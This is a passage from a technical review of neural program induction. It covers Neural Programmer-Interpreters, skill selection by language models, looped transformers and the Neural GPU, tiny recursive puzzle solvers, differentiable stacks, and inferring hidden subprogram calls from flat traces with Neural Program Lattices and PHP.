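The proof first shows that appliers always find the right programs. It assumes that every stored key has length one. The dot product of a key with itself is then 1, and its dot product with any other key is less than 1, so the best match is always the intended program. Without this condition, a search for the key (1, 0) could return a program stored under (2, 0), because their dot product is 2.

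The rest of the argument is an induction on how programs are built. Elementary actions are assumed to work correctly. If the programs in an applier's slots work, then the lookup finds the right template and programs, the verified detector gives the right answer, and the verified controller calls each slot at the right time, so the applier works too. Adding an applier doesn't change any existing weights or keys, so the argument still holds for the existing appliers.

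Like Cai and colleagues' proof, the theorem guarantees only that the system follows its program, not that the program itself is correct.

It also leaves open how many useful programs fit the templates. Xiao and colleagues propose that every recursive program can be rewritten to fit, but they give a conversion procedure and no formal proof. The procedure replaces multiple self-calls with a stack of subproblems and turns loops into tail recursion. It then repeatedly replaces any block of code that matches a template with an applier, trying tree recursion first and simple sequences last. They show the results for bubble sort, quicksort and graph traversal, which make the proposal plausible.

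Much of the system's generality also comes from hand-written parts. In the supervised version, the traces specify which template, detector and programs each applier uses, and the system copies the matching keys into the embedding without learning. Adding a program this way is ordinary programming in a small language, and an LSTM carries out the four templates. Xiao and colleagues also trained parts of the system from reward, including some appliers.

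### Choosing from a large library

The Combinatory NPI gives the controller few options, but whoever writes a new applier still has to choose from the whole library. Language models now face a similar choice when selecting from a list of skills, which are written procedures with short descriptions. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on synthetic skills. The models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200.

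Similar descriptions caused much of the difficulty. Neither model made errors with 20 clearly distinct skills, but adding one similar skill for each lowered accuracy by 7 to 30%. Choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on libraries of 60 or more skills from about 45% to about 84%. Xiao and colleagues' remedy is similar, since it also replaces one large choice with several small ones.

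Newer models may fail differently, by calling no skill rather than the wrong one. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this caused most errors. Accuracy fell when the library grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to 30. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), the library size at which accuracy drops depends on the search method, the skill descriptions and the overlap between skills. So Xiao and colleagues were right that large libraries can make selection harder, but the difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of programs.

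### Reading a new task from a demonstration

NPI needs training before it can run a new program. *Neural Task Programming* (Xu, Nair and colleagues, 2017) avoided this for robot tasks by giving the network a recorded demonstration of the task as input at run time. The recording is either a video or a list of object positions over time.

The main program receives the whole recording. When the network calls a subprogram, it marks where the relevant part of the recording starts and ends, and passes on only that part. A program for moving one object might receive the few seconds in which that object moves, and pass the first half to a program for picking it up. At the lowest level, the network reads the details of a single action, such as which object to grasp, from the part it receives.

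In one experiment, the robot had to sort four kinds of object into four containers, following whichever of the 256 possible assignments the demonstration showed. Xu and colleagues trained the system on four assignments that together covered every pairing of object and container, and tested it on the other 252. In simulation, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with 4 to 40 objects. The success rate of a network without subprograms fell from about 40% to about 25% as the number of objects increased from 4 to 40.

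In a block-stacking task, the model did better on new goals when it gave each subprogram only part of the demonstration than when it gave every subprogram the whole demonstration. The controller also had no recurrent memory, which helped it recover from mishaps. When a simulated adversary sometimes knocked over the towers, the controller's success rate fell from 86% to 66%, while the success rate of a version with recurrent memory fell from 88% to 42%.

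Training still required full execution traces, including the correct part of the demonstration for every call. The new tasks combined familiar steps in new ways, so the system did not have to learn any new subprograms.

### Freezing a library or letting it improve

Freezing protects old programs but also prevents them from improving. In *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries*, Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) kept training a shared library as new tasks arrived. They also reversed NPI's arrangement by having the system learn, for each task, readable source code that calls neural networks from the library. One of these networks learned to recognise handwritten digits and another arithmetic operators.

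The first eight tasks used two-by-two grids of handwritten symbols. One task was to add the digits in the top row, and the system received only the grid and the correct total. With 1,000 examples of a single addition task, none of the models tested did well, and they averaged about 40%. When the tasks came in sequence, Gaunt and colleagues' system reached 86 to 87% on the addition tasks and 98 to 100% on the operator tasks. Purely neural baselines ended between 24% and 60%.

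Accuracy on the first task kept rising after its examples stopped, because later tasks improved the digit recogniser they shared with it. The library may have avoided forgetting because code that doesn't call a network sends that network no training signal. Gaunt and colleagues also made the library learn 100 times more slowly than the code, but a baseline with the same setting still forgot.

The last task was to evaluate handwritten expressions of varying length. Only two of 100 training runs on expressions with two digits found the correct loop. The loop works for any length, but its digit recogniser was only 97.5% accurate. If errors are independent, it would read every digit in a 16-digit expression correctly about two times in three.

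Gaunt and colleagues also limited the library's growth to at most one untrained network per task, because a program choosing among several would effectively train them as one large network that nobody could later separate.

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, returned to frozen components, adding a network to the library only after proving that it computes its target on every allowed input. Their tasks concerned family relations and graphs. For instance, a network that detects paths of at most six steps reused earlier ones for two and four steps. The final library covered all 14 tasks, but only 74 of 100 attempts succeeded on the ten main tasks and 22 of 40 on the rest. The proofs required a formula for each target, and the researchers specified which earlier programs each new one could use and which it had to use.

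### Learning to run programs written as text

A network can also read a new program as text, so it needs no new embedding. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to run MicroPy, a small programming language that can express any computation. The transformer takes the program and the current state of the calculation as input and predicts one small step at a time. Each step either looks up a definition or value, or applies one of a fixed set of rules to simplify an expression. When a procedure call ends, a separate mechanism deletes the call's intermediate steps and keeps the result, much as a call stack discards a finished call.

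The training programs were random and did nothing useful. The trained transformer then ran programs written by people, including binary addition, multiplication and a solver for logical formulas, without producing a wrong token. The longest run took 7,552 lines, compared with a maximum of 128 in training. As with the four templates, the network learned a finite set of steps that is enough to run programs it has never seen. Each step still had to fit within the network's input window of 4,096 tokens, which limits the size of the programs and data it can handle.

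## Repeating the same network block without a call stack

NPI, the Combinatory NPI and the MicroPy transformer all need a mechanism that starts subprograms and restores the caller afterwards. A simpler design repeats the same block of network layers, with more repetitions for larger inputs, and needs no such mechanism.

Repeating the same network block is a loop, although recent papers often call it recursion or recursive reasoning. No program calls another, so there are no callers to keep on a stack or return to.

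### A looped transformer, pass by pass

An ordinary transformer sends its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights, so it does the same number of steps for a three-digit sum as for a thirty-digit one. A looped transformer has only a few layers and reuses them. The version that Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) describe in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* works as follows:

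1. **Input.** The model turns every symbol into a vector. The input includes blank places for the answer.
2. **Shared block.** A few transformer layers process all the vectors and produce a new vector for each position.
3. **Next pass.** The model adds the original input vectors to the result and sends the sum through the same block again. This step, called input injection, keeps the question available in every pass.
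4. **Stopping.** After $T$ passes, an output layer turns the final vectors into symbols, filling in the whole answer at once.

If $E$ stands for the input vectors, $F$ for the shared block and $H_k$ for the vectors after pass $k$, then

$$H_0 = 0, \qquad H_k = F(H_{k-1} + E), \qquad k = 1, \dots, T$$

To show that such a loop can add, Fan and colleagues wrote a program for binary addition by hand. Each pass adds the two rows without carrying, and puts the carries in a second row, one column to the left. The next pass then adds these two rows. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, it takes three passes:

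| After pass | Sum without carries | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

Each pass processes all the columns at once but moves a carry by only one column, so adding two $n$-digit numbers takes up to $n + 1$ passes.

The trained network may use a different method, because training checks only its final answer. But the same block must produce the right answer after seven passes on seven-digit sums and after eight on eight-digit sums, which favours a step that can be repeated.

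After training on strings of up to 20 digits, the looped model determined with almost perfect accuracy whether binary strings of more than 40 digits contained an odd number of 1s. It also added and copied strings ten digits longer than those in training almost without error, while an ordinary transformer of comparable depth failed. A model that always made 20 passes did better than the ordinary transformer on some tasks, but worse than the model whose number of passes grew with the input.

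In these tests, Fan and colleagues told the model how many passes to make, which is a substantial hint because NPI has to learn when to stop. They also tried doing without the hint, by letting the model make more passes than necessary and choosing the pass after which it gave its own answer the highest probability. When the pass was chosen separately for each input, this worked almost as well for tasks like addition and copying, where the answer stays the same for some passes after it appears. It worked less well for tasks where the answer soon changes again. Training still needed the correct number of passes for every example.

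### Loops and calls compared

| | A pass in a looped transformer | A call in NPI |
|---|---|---|
| What state is kept? | A vector for every position in the input | The hidden state of the running program; the data are on the scratch pad |
| Is it reset? | No, each pass starts from the result of the last | Yes, to zero at the start of every call |
| Can a caller resume? | There is no caller, and each pass overwrites the previous vectors | Yes, the stack restores its hidden state, program and arguments |
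| Who sets the number of steps? | A formula based on the input's length, a fixed number or a stopping rule | The controller, which decides after each step whether to return |

The loop keeps one advantage of subprograms, since whatever the block learns is available at every step. It also needs much less supervision than NPI. Training requires questions, answers and perhaps the number of passes, but no traces.

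However, the network has to store its intermediate results in the same vectors that it repeatedly updates. Cai and colleagues' proof method also does not apply, because these vectors can take infinitely many values and depend on the whole input.

### The Neural GPU

The idea is older than looped transformers. Kaiser and Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU in 2015, the same year as NPI. It stores the input in a grid of vectors, four cells wide and as long as the input. Two layers update every cell from the cells around it, and the network applies these layers $n$ times to an input of $n$ symbols. It has about 30,000 weights and learns from input-output pairs alone.

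After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, the best models added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error in the tests. No earlier network had learned to multiply numbers much longer than those it was trained on. But of the 729 models that Kaiser and Sutskever trained with different settings and starting points, only a few were still correct at 2,000 bits.

The tests used random numbers, which hid the failures on long carries that Price and colleagues later found. They also found that one model that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with less than 1% error could calculate 2 × 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. With such padding, one model got 38 of the 100 products of single digits wrong.

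Models trained from different starting points failed on different padded products, so averaging several models fixed those errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, because all the models failed on them. The best of the 1,121 addition models handled carries of up to 112 digits. Price and colleagues estimated that it would take about 200 million training runs to find one that could handle a 1,000-digit carry.

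Two layers can move information two cells per pass, so $n$ passes are enough for a carry to cross the whole input. The obstacle was that the models had not learned a step that worked every time.

Later versions improved the results without removing this uncertainty. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) trained five models to multiply five-digit decimal numbers, writing each digit as four bits. Two of the models multiplied 50-digit numbers with less than 1% error.

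### Following the balls

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested looped transformers on a task that has no nesting and requires very little memory. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, and pairs of them swap balls. After the last swap, the model must identify who holds which ball. However many swaps take place, only 120 arrangements are possible.

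The models trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, with only the final arrangement given as the correct answer. One model applied the same transformer layer once for each swap. The comparison models were an ordinary seven-layer transformer that used about the same amount of computation, and larger versions of both models. The table shows how often each model got all five balls right, averaged over three training runs.

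| Number of swaps | One layer, repeated | Seven separate layers | Four wider layers, repeated | Twelve wider separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 19 | 90.6% | 28.1% | 99.4% | 38.1% |
| 20 to 40 | 4.6% | 0% | 35.1% | 0% |
| 40 to 80 | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Both smaller models were perfect on new examples with up to 10 swaps. Repetition extended the range, and a larger repeated block extended it further, but every model eventually failed.

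Each step of the one-layer model must have become less reliable as the sequences grew. If the model had made independent mistakes at a constant rate, its 90.6% accuracy at about 15 swaps would imply about 82% at 30 swaps, but its accuracy for 20 to 40 swaps was only 4.6%.

The input format mattered as much as the repetition. The models above received each swap as a single symbol, with no information about positions. When the input also numbered the positions, accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18%, probably because longer sequences contain position numbers that did not appear in training. When the input described each swap in a short sentence, accuracy fell to 0.3% with position numbers, and the model did not learn the task without them.

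A few extra passes helped more than many. One model solved 20% of the problems with 20 to 40 swaps when it made one pass per swap, 29.4% with a quarter more passes, and 24.4% with three times as many. Extra passes did not help on problems with more than 40 swaps.

### When to stop

Jung and colleagues based the number of passes on the number of swaps. But for most questions, nobody knows in advance how many steps the answer takes. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) therefore trained looped transformers without matching the number of passes to the problem.

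Their models learned a made-up network of facts and had to follow chains of relations, as in "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". An ordinary transformer may store a fact only in its early layers, which have already run by the time the model needs that fact for the second step. A looped transformer uses the same weights on every pass, so every pass can look up every fact. In a test with two-step chains, only the looped models could combine facts that had never appeared in a chain during training.

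Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 12 steps. When tested with the same number of passes as in training, the models could not follow much longer chains. With more passes at test time, a model trained with eight passes could follow chains of 19 steps, and one trained with six could follow chains of 14. A model trained with a random number of passes, from two to eight, also reached 19 steps.

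Too many passes made the answers worse, an effect that researchers call overthinking. The model's preference for the correct answer grew with each pass, peaked and then declined, even on easy questions. Kohli and colleagues found that stopping the loop once the answer no longer changed was often too early, because the model could settle temporarily on a low-confidence answer. Their rule requires both a stable answer and high confidence before the loop stops.

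### Why long runs break down

Sharing weights does not guarantee length generalisation. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained models based on designs by Fan and colleagues and by Kohli and colleagues, using the same three kinds of task for both. On chains of relations, the Fan design generalised to longer chains in all six settings they tried, but the Kohli design did so in only three.

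The two designs learned different procedures. In Fan and colleagues' design, the model kept the current item of the chain at a marker at the end of the input and moved its attention along the list by one relation per pass. In Kohli and colleagues' design, the current item itself moved along the list. Both procedures worked for a few steps beyond the training length and then deteriorated.

An experiment with the first design shows how the stored state deteriorates. On inputs of length 30, the model applied the relations at positions 12 to 19 correctly only 5.5% of the time. Liang and colleagues then replaced the vector at the marker with the vector from the same pass of a run on only the first 20 symbols, and accuracy on the same relations rose to 83.6%. The model could still do the steps, but the longer input had degraded the state it used. NPI's controller avoids this problem because it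 receives only the cells under its pointers.

In the second design, one could still identify the stored item from its vector in 96.9% of cases after extra passes, but the model could hardly use it for the next step. The average probability it gave to the correct next item dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. A digit on NPI's scratch pad does not change in this way before NPI uses it. Neither design reliably corrected its mistakes, so an error at one step usually made the rest of the chain wrong.

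Success also depended on the arithmetic of the task. In one task, the model repeatedly multiplied a running value by the next number in the list, added 1 and kept the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $M$. Fan and colleagues' design generalised for all five non-prime values of $M$ tested, but for only one of the three primes.

The likely reason is that a non-prime $M$ often makes earlier results irrelevant. With $M = 50$, for example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so later results don't depend on which of them came before. With a prime $M$, multiplying by any number from 1 to $M - 1$ keeps different values different. For $M = 50$, Liang and colleagues could barely detect the earlier intermediate values in the model's vectors, although its answers were right. Correct answers on longer inputs therefore don't prove that a looped model carries out the intended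 steps.

### Fewer steps through a tree

If long runs are the problem, a network can also shorten them. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one vector is left. The same small network does all the combining. To find out whether eight binary digits contain an odd number of 1s, it would ideally work like this:

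```
1   0   1   1   0   1   0   0
  1       0       1       0
      1               1
              0                 (even)
```

Eight symbols need three levels, 40 need six, and 500 need nine. A network trained on up to 40 symbols therefore needs only three more levels to handle 500.

The result should not depend on how the tree groups the symbols, so the combining operation must be associative, meaning that combining $a$ and $b$ first and then $c$ gives the same result as combining $a$ with the combination of $b$ and $c$. Pert and colleagues encouraged this by basing the operation on a sum, with learned gates that control how much each part contributes. On one arithmetic task, the gated version scored 100%, while a plain sum scored 32.6%.

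The network was tested on 21 tasks that a finite-state machine can solve. After training on sequences of up to 40 symbols, it was correct on every test sequence of 41 to 500 symbols in 18 of the tasks. The other three tasks were to check whether brackets match when nested at most 6, 8 or 12 deep, and it scored 98.5%, 98.1% and 96% respectively. After training on sequences of up to 100 symbols, it scored at least 99.9% on all three.

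Pert and colleagues attribute the errors to combinations that short sequences rarely contain. As with Cai and colleagues' verification sets, generalisation to longer inputs depends on whether short examples cover every situation, and deeper nesting produces more situations.

The tree's shape depends only on the input's length, although it resembles recursion on two halves of a problem. This is a handicap when the input has its own structure, as in ListOps, the task of evaluating nested lists of operations such as "the largest of 2, 9 and the smallest of 4 and 7". The network trained on expressions of up to 40 symbols and three levels of nesting, and its accuracy was about 40% on expressions of 101 to 200 symbols with up to five levels. Other tree-shaped networks did no better on these, and every model in the comparison lost accuracy on longer expressions.

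### Two small networks for puzzles

The word "recursive" has become popular mainly through two small networks for solving puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the first, HRM, which has 27 million weights. One of its two parts updates its vectors more often than the other, an arrangement based on the brain.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both parts with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps a current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$, both vectors. In each round, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and does this three times. During training, the answer is compared with the solution after every round, and the next round starts from the current $y$ and $z$, for up to 16 rounds.

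On difficult Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 puzzles for training, HRM solved 55% and TRM 87.4%. An ordinary network with as many weights as HRM solved none. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested what happens when one changes a single part of TRM:

| Version of TRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% |
| Fewer updates: two of the notes and one of the answer, done twice | 73.7% |
| Four layers instead of two, with half as many updates of the notes | 79.5% |
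| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
| One set of vectors for both notes and answer | 71.9% |
| Training signal passes through only the last updates | 56.5% |

Repeating a small network therefore worked better than using a larger one with fewer repetitions, but increasing the updates beyond the standard number lowered the score to 84.2%. The last row has as many repetitions as the standard version, so its low score shows that performance also depends heavily on how the network is trained to use them.

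The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of visual puzzles, found in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM's two-part hierarchy made little difference compared with a transformer of similar size, while the outer rounds mattered a great deal. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of that analysis, training with several rounds instead of one raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, but repeating the updates within each round raised it only from 35.7% to 39%.

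Later work mostly agrees. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several analyses in which models without the hierarchy did about as well. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also finds that comparing the answer with the solution after every round seems to be a main source of the gains. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes much of the performance to training on many altered copies of each puzzle.

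These experiments provide little evidence about generalisation to longer inputs, because every Sudoku has 81 cells and the networks repeat their steps to improve an answer of fixed size. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small repeated networks do well because they are less likely to memorise the few training examples, but has no theory to support this.

### Which tasks need a stack

A task needs a stack, or an equivalent, when it involves pausing one piece of work to complete another and then returning to the first. Evaluating 3 × (2 + (4 − 1)) requires setting aside "3 ×" and then "2 +", working out 4 − 1, and completing the two unfinished operations in reverse order. Following the balls involves no unfinished work, because each swap replaces one arrangement with the next.

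| Task | What must be remembered | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | One bit | Repetition |
| Addition, with the digits aligned | The carry and the current column | Repetition |
| Swapping five balls | One of 120 arrangements | Repetition |
| Matching brackets, at most 12 deep | The current depth | Repetition |
| Evaluating expressions nested to any depth | An unfinished operation for each open bracket | A stack or an equivalent memory |
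| Quicksort | The ranges still to sort | A stack or an equivalent memory |

He and Wu make the same distinction. In their theory, tasks solvable with a fixed number of states need no further memory, while nested tasks need a memory in which the learner can retrace its steps. A call moves forward and records the unfinished work, and a return moves back to that record.

Experiments broadly support this. Fan and colleagues cite a large comparison by Delétang and colleagues, in which only networks with a stack or similar memory handled longer inputs on some tasks that a fixed number of states cannot solve. Jürß and colleagues also found that their network did best on depth-first search when it had a stack for each vertex.

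But the memory need not be a call stack. The Neural GPU's grid grows with the input, and after training on sequences of up to 41 symbols, it reversed sequences of up to 4,001 without an error in Kaiser and Sutskever's tests. Reversal is a typical use of a stack, because the last symbol in must be the first out. Arithmetic expressions with several operations were much harder: Price and colleagues trained a Neural GPU on binary expressions of 41 symbols, and it solved only 30% of those with 201. A loop can have enough memory for unfinished work, but the network must learn to store and recover that work, whereas NPI's call stack saves and restores the controller's state automatically.

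## Inferring subprograms from demonstrations that show only the actions

NPI learns when to call subprograms and when to return by training on full execution traces, but flat traces, which show only the actions, are easier to collect. For example, software can record every click a person makes, but not how the person groups the clicks into subtasks. Two teams therefore trained NPI-like systems mainly on flat traces and treated the calls as hidden variables that the training method must infer.

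### One trace, many call structures

When NPI adds 6 and 5 in the rightmost column of 96 + 125, it takes four actions before it moves to the next column. It writes 1 in the answer row (W), moves the carry pointer left (L), writes a carry of 1 (C) and moves the pointer back to the right (R). Brackets can mark the actions that belong to a subprogram:

| Call structure | Meaning | Moves by the controller, with calls and returns |
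|---|---|---|
| W L C R | No subprograms | 5 |
| W (L C R) | One subprogram handles the carry | 7 |
| (W L) (C R) | Two subprograms do half the work each | 9 |
| W (L (C R)) | One subprogram calls another | 9 |

Reed and de Freitas's traces use the second structure, but all four produce the same actions. Other columns provide some evidence about which is best. A column without a carry needs only W, so the subprogram (W L) would be useless there, while W (L C R) can leave out the call. But the version without subprograms also fits both kinds of column. Li and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because infinitely many hierarchies can fit the same actions.

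Even without nesting, the number of possible structures grows very fast. Suppose there are three subprograms and every action belongs to one of them. The first action can start any of the three. Each later action either continues the current subprogram or starts a new call to one of the three, which makes four options. Four actions therefore have 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192 possible structures, and the 21 actions of the whole sum have more than three trillion.

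### Adding up the hidden calls

In Li and colleagues' Neural Program Lattices (NPL), the controller chooses an elementary action (OP), a call (PUSH) or a return (POP) at each step. For W (L C R), its moves are OP, PUSH, OP, OP, OP, POP and POP. The probability $P(\pi)$ of a full trace $\pi$ is the product of the probabilities of its moves, including the probabilities of the action chosen at each OP and the program chosen at each PUSH.

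A flat trace $\lambda$ doesn't show which full trace produced it, so its probability is the sum over all the full traces that contain exactly its actions. Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of this sum:

$$\log P(\lambda) = \log \sum_{\pi \to \lambda} P(\pi)$$

Training then weights each full trace by its share of the sum. If W (L C R) has a probability of 0.03, (W L) (C R) has 0.01 and the rest are negligible, the first gets three quarters of the weight. The structures to which the controller already assigns the highest probability therefore have the most influence on what it learns next.

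Li and colleagues could not compute this sum directly, because it has too many terms and each path can have a different stack. They started from connectionist temporal classification, a method for speech recognition. A speech network produces an output for every short slice of audio, but the transcript doesn't show which slices belong to which word. The method lets the network output a blank and adds up the probabilities of all the ways to place the blanks.

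Calls and returns can play the role of blanks, since neither changes the scratch pad. If $y_i^t$ is the probability of having produced the first $i$ actions correctly after $t$ steps, then

$$y_i^t = p^t(\lambda_i)\, y_{i-1}^{t-1} + p^t(\mathrm{blank})\, y_i^{t-1}$$

The controller has either just taken action $i$, or took it earlier and has just made a call or return. This calculation adds up all the alignments without listing them, but it assumes that earlier outputs don't affect the network's later inputs. In NPI they do, because a call changes the running program and resets the hidden state.

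### A stack made of averages

To handle the stack, Li and colleagues adapted an idea from Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*. An ordinary stack is difficult to train because pushing and popping are all-or-nothing choices, and gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. Joulin and Mikolov's network instead gives each move a probability and replaces the stack with the weighted average of the possible results. If $s_t[0]$ is the top entry, $s_t[1]$ the one below it, and $v_t$ the value to push, the new top is

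$$s_t[0] = p(\mathrm{push})\,v_t + p(\mathrm{pop})\,s_{t-1}[1] + p(\mathrm{keep})\,s_{t-1}[0]$$

Suppose the top entry is 0.8, the one below it is 0.2, and the network would push 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.5 for pushing, 0.3 for popping and 0.2 for keeping the stack as it is, the new top is (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.52, a value that none of the three moves would give alone.

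Joulin and Mikolov's network learned to use its stacks without any examples of pushes and pops. They trained it on sequences that require counting, such as a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, with runs of fewer than 20 symbols, and tested it on runs of up to 60. When the network averaged the results of pushing and popping, small errors built up over long sequences, and on one of the five counting tasks it was correct at only 43.3% of the lengths. When it chose a single action at each step during testing, it was correct at every length on all five tasks. The network also learned binary addition, using one of its ten stacks for the carry, but in some training attempts it failed to generalise to longer numbers.

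These stacks hold data, whereas NPI's stack holds suspended callers. Li and colleagues averaged the callers' hidden states, programs and arguments in the same way. After each step, the controller's new hidden state is

$$p(\mathrm{OP})\,h_{new} + p(\mathrm{POP})\,h_{caller} + p(\mathrm{PUSH}) \cdot 0$$

where $h_{new}$ is the LSTM's new state and $h_{caller}$ the state saved by the caller. The zero is the state reset at the start of a call. Averaging is only necessary in training. In use, the controller takes the most probable move at each step and works with an ordinary stack.

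### Grouping the paths

A single average over all paths mixes situations that have little in common, such as a path that has finished the column and one that has barely started it. Li and colleagues therefore keep a separate average for each combination of call depth $l$ and number of completed actions $i$. These combinations form a grid at every step, and the grids for successive steps form the lattice. The probability of having reached a given cell is

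$$
\begin{aligned}
y_i^{t+1,\,l} ={}& p_{i-1}^{t,\,l}(\mathrm{OP})\; p_{i-1}^{t,\,l}(\lambda_i)\; y_{i-1}^{t,\,l} \\
&+ p_i^{t,\,l-1}(\mathrm{PUSH})\; y_i^{t,\,l-1} \\
&+ p_i^{t,\,l+1}(\mathrm{POP})\; y_i^{t,\,l+1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The three lines correspond to taking action $i$ at the same depth, calling a subprogram from one level up, and returning from one level down. The training objective counts only the paths that have completed all $I$ actions and then return from the main program, at depth 0:

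$$\log \sum_t p_I^{t,\,0}(\mathrm{POP})\; y_I^{t,\,0}$$

In the example, two paths reach depth 1 with one action done after two steps. The controller can write the digit and then call a subprogram, or call a subprogram that writes the digit. Suppose the first move is a write with probability 0.6 and a call with probability 0.2, and the second move each path requires has probability 0.5. The paths then have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the cell's probability is their sum, 0.4.

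Both paths leave the scratch pad in the same condition, so the lattice represents the pad exactly. But their hidden states differ. The first path has just started a call, so its state is zero, while the second has a state $h$ from writing the digit. The cell stores the weighted average, $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times h$, which matches neither path's state, so the probabilities calculated from this point on are approximate.

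| Method | Scratch pad | Call stack | Counts only paths that return from every call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every path | Exact | Exact | Yes | Grows exponentially |
| NPL | Exact | Averaged within each cell | Yes | Medium |
| One average for all paths | Averaged | Averaged | No | Lowest |

The savings are large. With three levels of programs, the 21 actions of 96 + 125 need at most 66 cells per step, because there are 22 possible counts of completed actions at each level.

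An exact sum over all possible sequences of stack moves is possible when the stack holds only a few kinds of symbol. DuSell and Chiang (2021), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks*, connected an LSTM to such a stack and computed this sum in time proportional to the cube of the input's length. A tall stack is a shorter stack with one more symbol on top, so exponentially many stacks can share stored parts. NPI cannot use this method directly, because its stack holds hidden states that depend on the history of each sequence.

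DuSell and Chiang's work also shows why an exact sum may not be enough for learning. The probability of a long sequence of moves is a product of many numbers below 1, so the correct sequence may at first contribute almost nothing to the sum. They found that an earlier version of their model, when trained on strings whose second half mirrors the first, learned the middle first and worked outwards more and more slowly. They improved learning by giving the moves weights that don't have to add up to 1.

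More recent work also adds such stacks to transformers. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* describes the top of Joulin and Mikolov's stack as a weighted average over all valid sequences of moves, and *StackTrans* (2025) places a similar stack of hidden states between transformer layers. Like Joulin and Mikolov's stacks, these store data and do not call named subprograms.

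### Ten full traces and 150 flat ones

Li and colleagues tested NPL on addition with 16 traces for each length from 1 to 10 digits, of which only one per length was a full trace. They first trained the controller on the ten full traces, then on a mixture of full and action-only traces.

NPL performed about as well on sums of up to 1,000 digits as NPI did with 16 full traces per length. Since NPI could not handle sums longer than ten digits with one full trace per length, NPL's ability to handle longer sums must have come from the flat traces. In a comparison by Fox and colleagues, based on results supplied by Li's team, NPL got every test sum right at 500 digits but not at 1,000. As with NPI, Li and colleagues' averages are for the best of 25 training runs.

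The ten full traces already show how ADD, CARRY and the other programs call each other, so the result doesn't show that NPL discovered the subprograms. But the 55 columns in those traces can cover only a fraction of the 200 combinations of digits and carry. The flat traces add another 825 columns, and they may have helped mainly by training NPL on more combinations within a structure it already had.

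Rampersad (2017), in *Neural Program Lattices: Learning through Weak Supervision*, found that NPL learned nothing when the full traces were removed. An untrained controller has almost no chance of producing a whole trace correctly, so the objective gave it no useful signal. With a different objective, NPL learned to reproduce the actions but hardly used subprogram calls.

Li and colleagues also introduced a building task called NanoCraft. An agent on a six-by-six grid must build a rectangular building with a given position, size, colour and material, without placing blocks where some already stand. The main program calls subprograms that walk to the corner and build each wall. NPL clearly outperformed NPI when only some of the traces were full, but it was far from reliable. It completed 50.2% of the test buildings correctly with 64 traces, 16 of them full, and 72.4% with 64 full traces. Both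 figures are from the best of ten runs with different starting points, chosen on separate validation examples.

### Replacing the hidden state with a counter

NPL needs averages because the LSTM's hidden state can differ on every path. Fox and colleagues' Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures (PHP) avoid the averaging by keeping only the call stack and a step count for each procedure on it. Each procedure has one small network that chooses its next step and another that decides whether to return. Both receive the current observation and the procedure's step count.

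Two paths that have reached the same procedure at the same step count behave identically from then on, so merging them loses nothing. For a main program with one level of procedures below it, this makes the sum over hidden calls exact. Let $\phi_t(h, \tau)$ be the probability that the model has produced the demonstrated actions before time $t$ and that procedure $h$ is now at step $\tau$. The procedure takes the demonstrated action $a_t$ with probability $\eta_h^\tau(a_t)$ and then returns with probability $\psi_h^\tau$. If it doesn't return, its count goes up by one:

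$$\phi_{t+1}(h, \tau+1) = \phi_t(h, \tau)\,\eta_h^\tau(a_t)\,(1 - \psi_h^\tau)$$

If it returns, the main program calls some procedure $h'$ with probability $\rho(h')$, and the count starts again at zero:

$$\phi_{t+1}(h', 0) = \rho(h') \sum_{h,\tau} \phi_t(h, \tau)\,\eta_h^\tau(a_t)\,\psi_h^\tau$$

A similar pass from the end of the trace gives the probability of the remaining actions. Multiplying the two and dividing by the probability of the whole trace gives the probability that a given procedure took each action. Training then weights each procedure's examples by these probabilities. With four actions and three procedures, the method needs only 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 = 30 combinations of time, procedure and count to cover all 192 structures.

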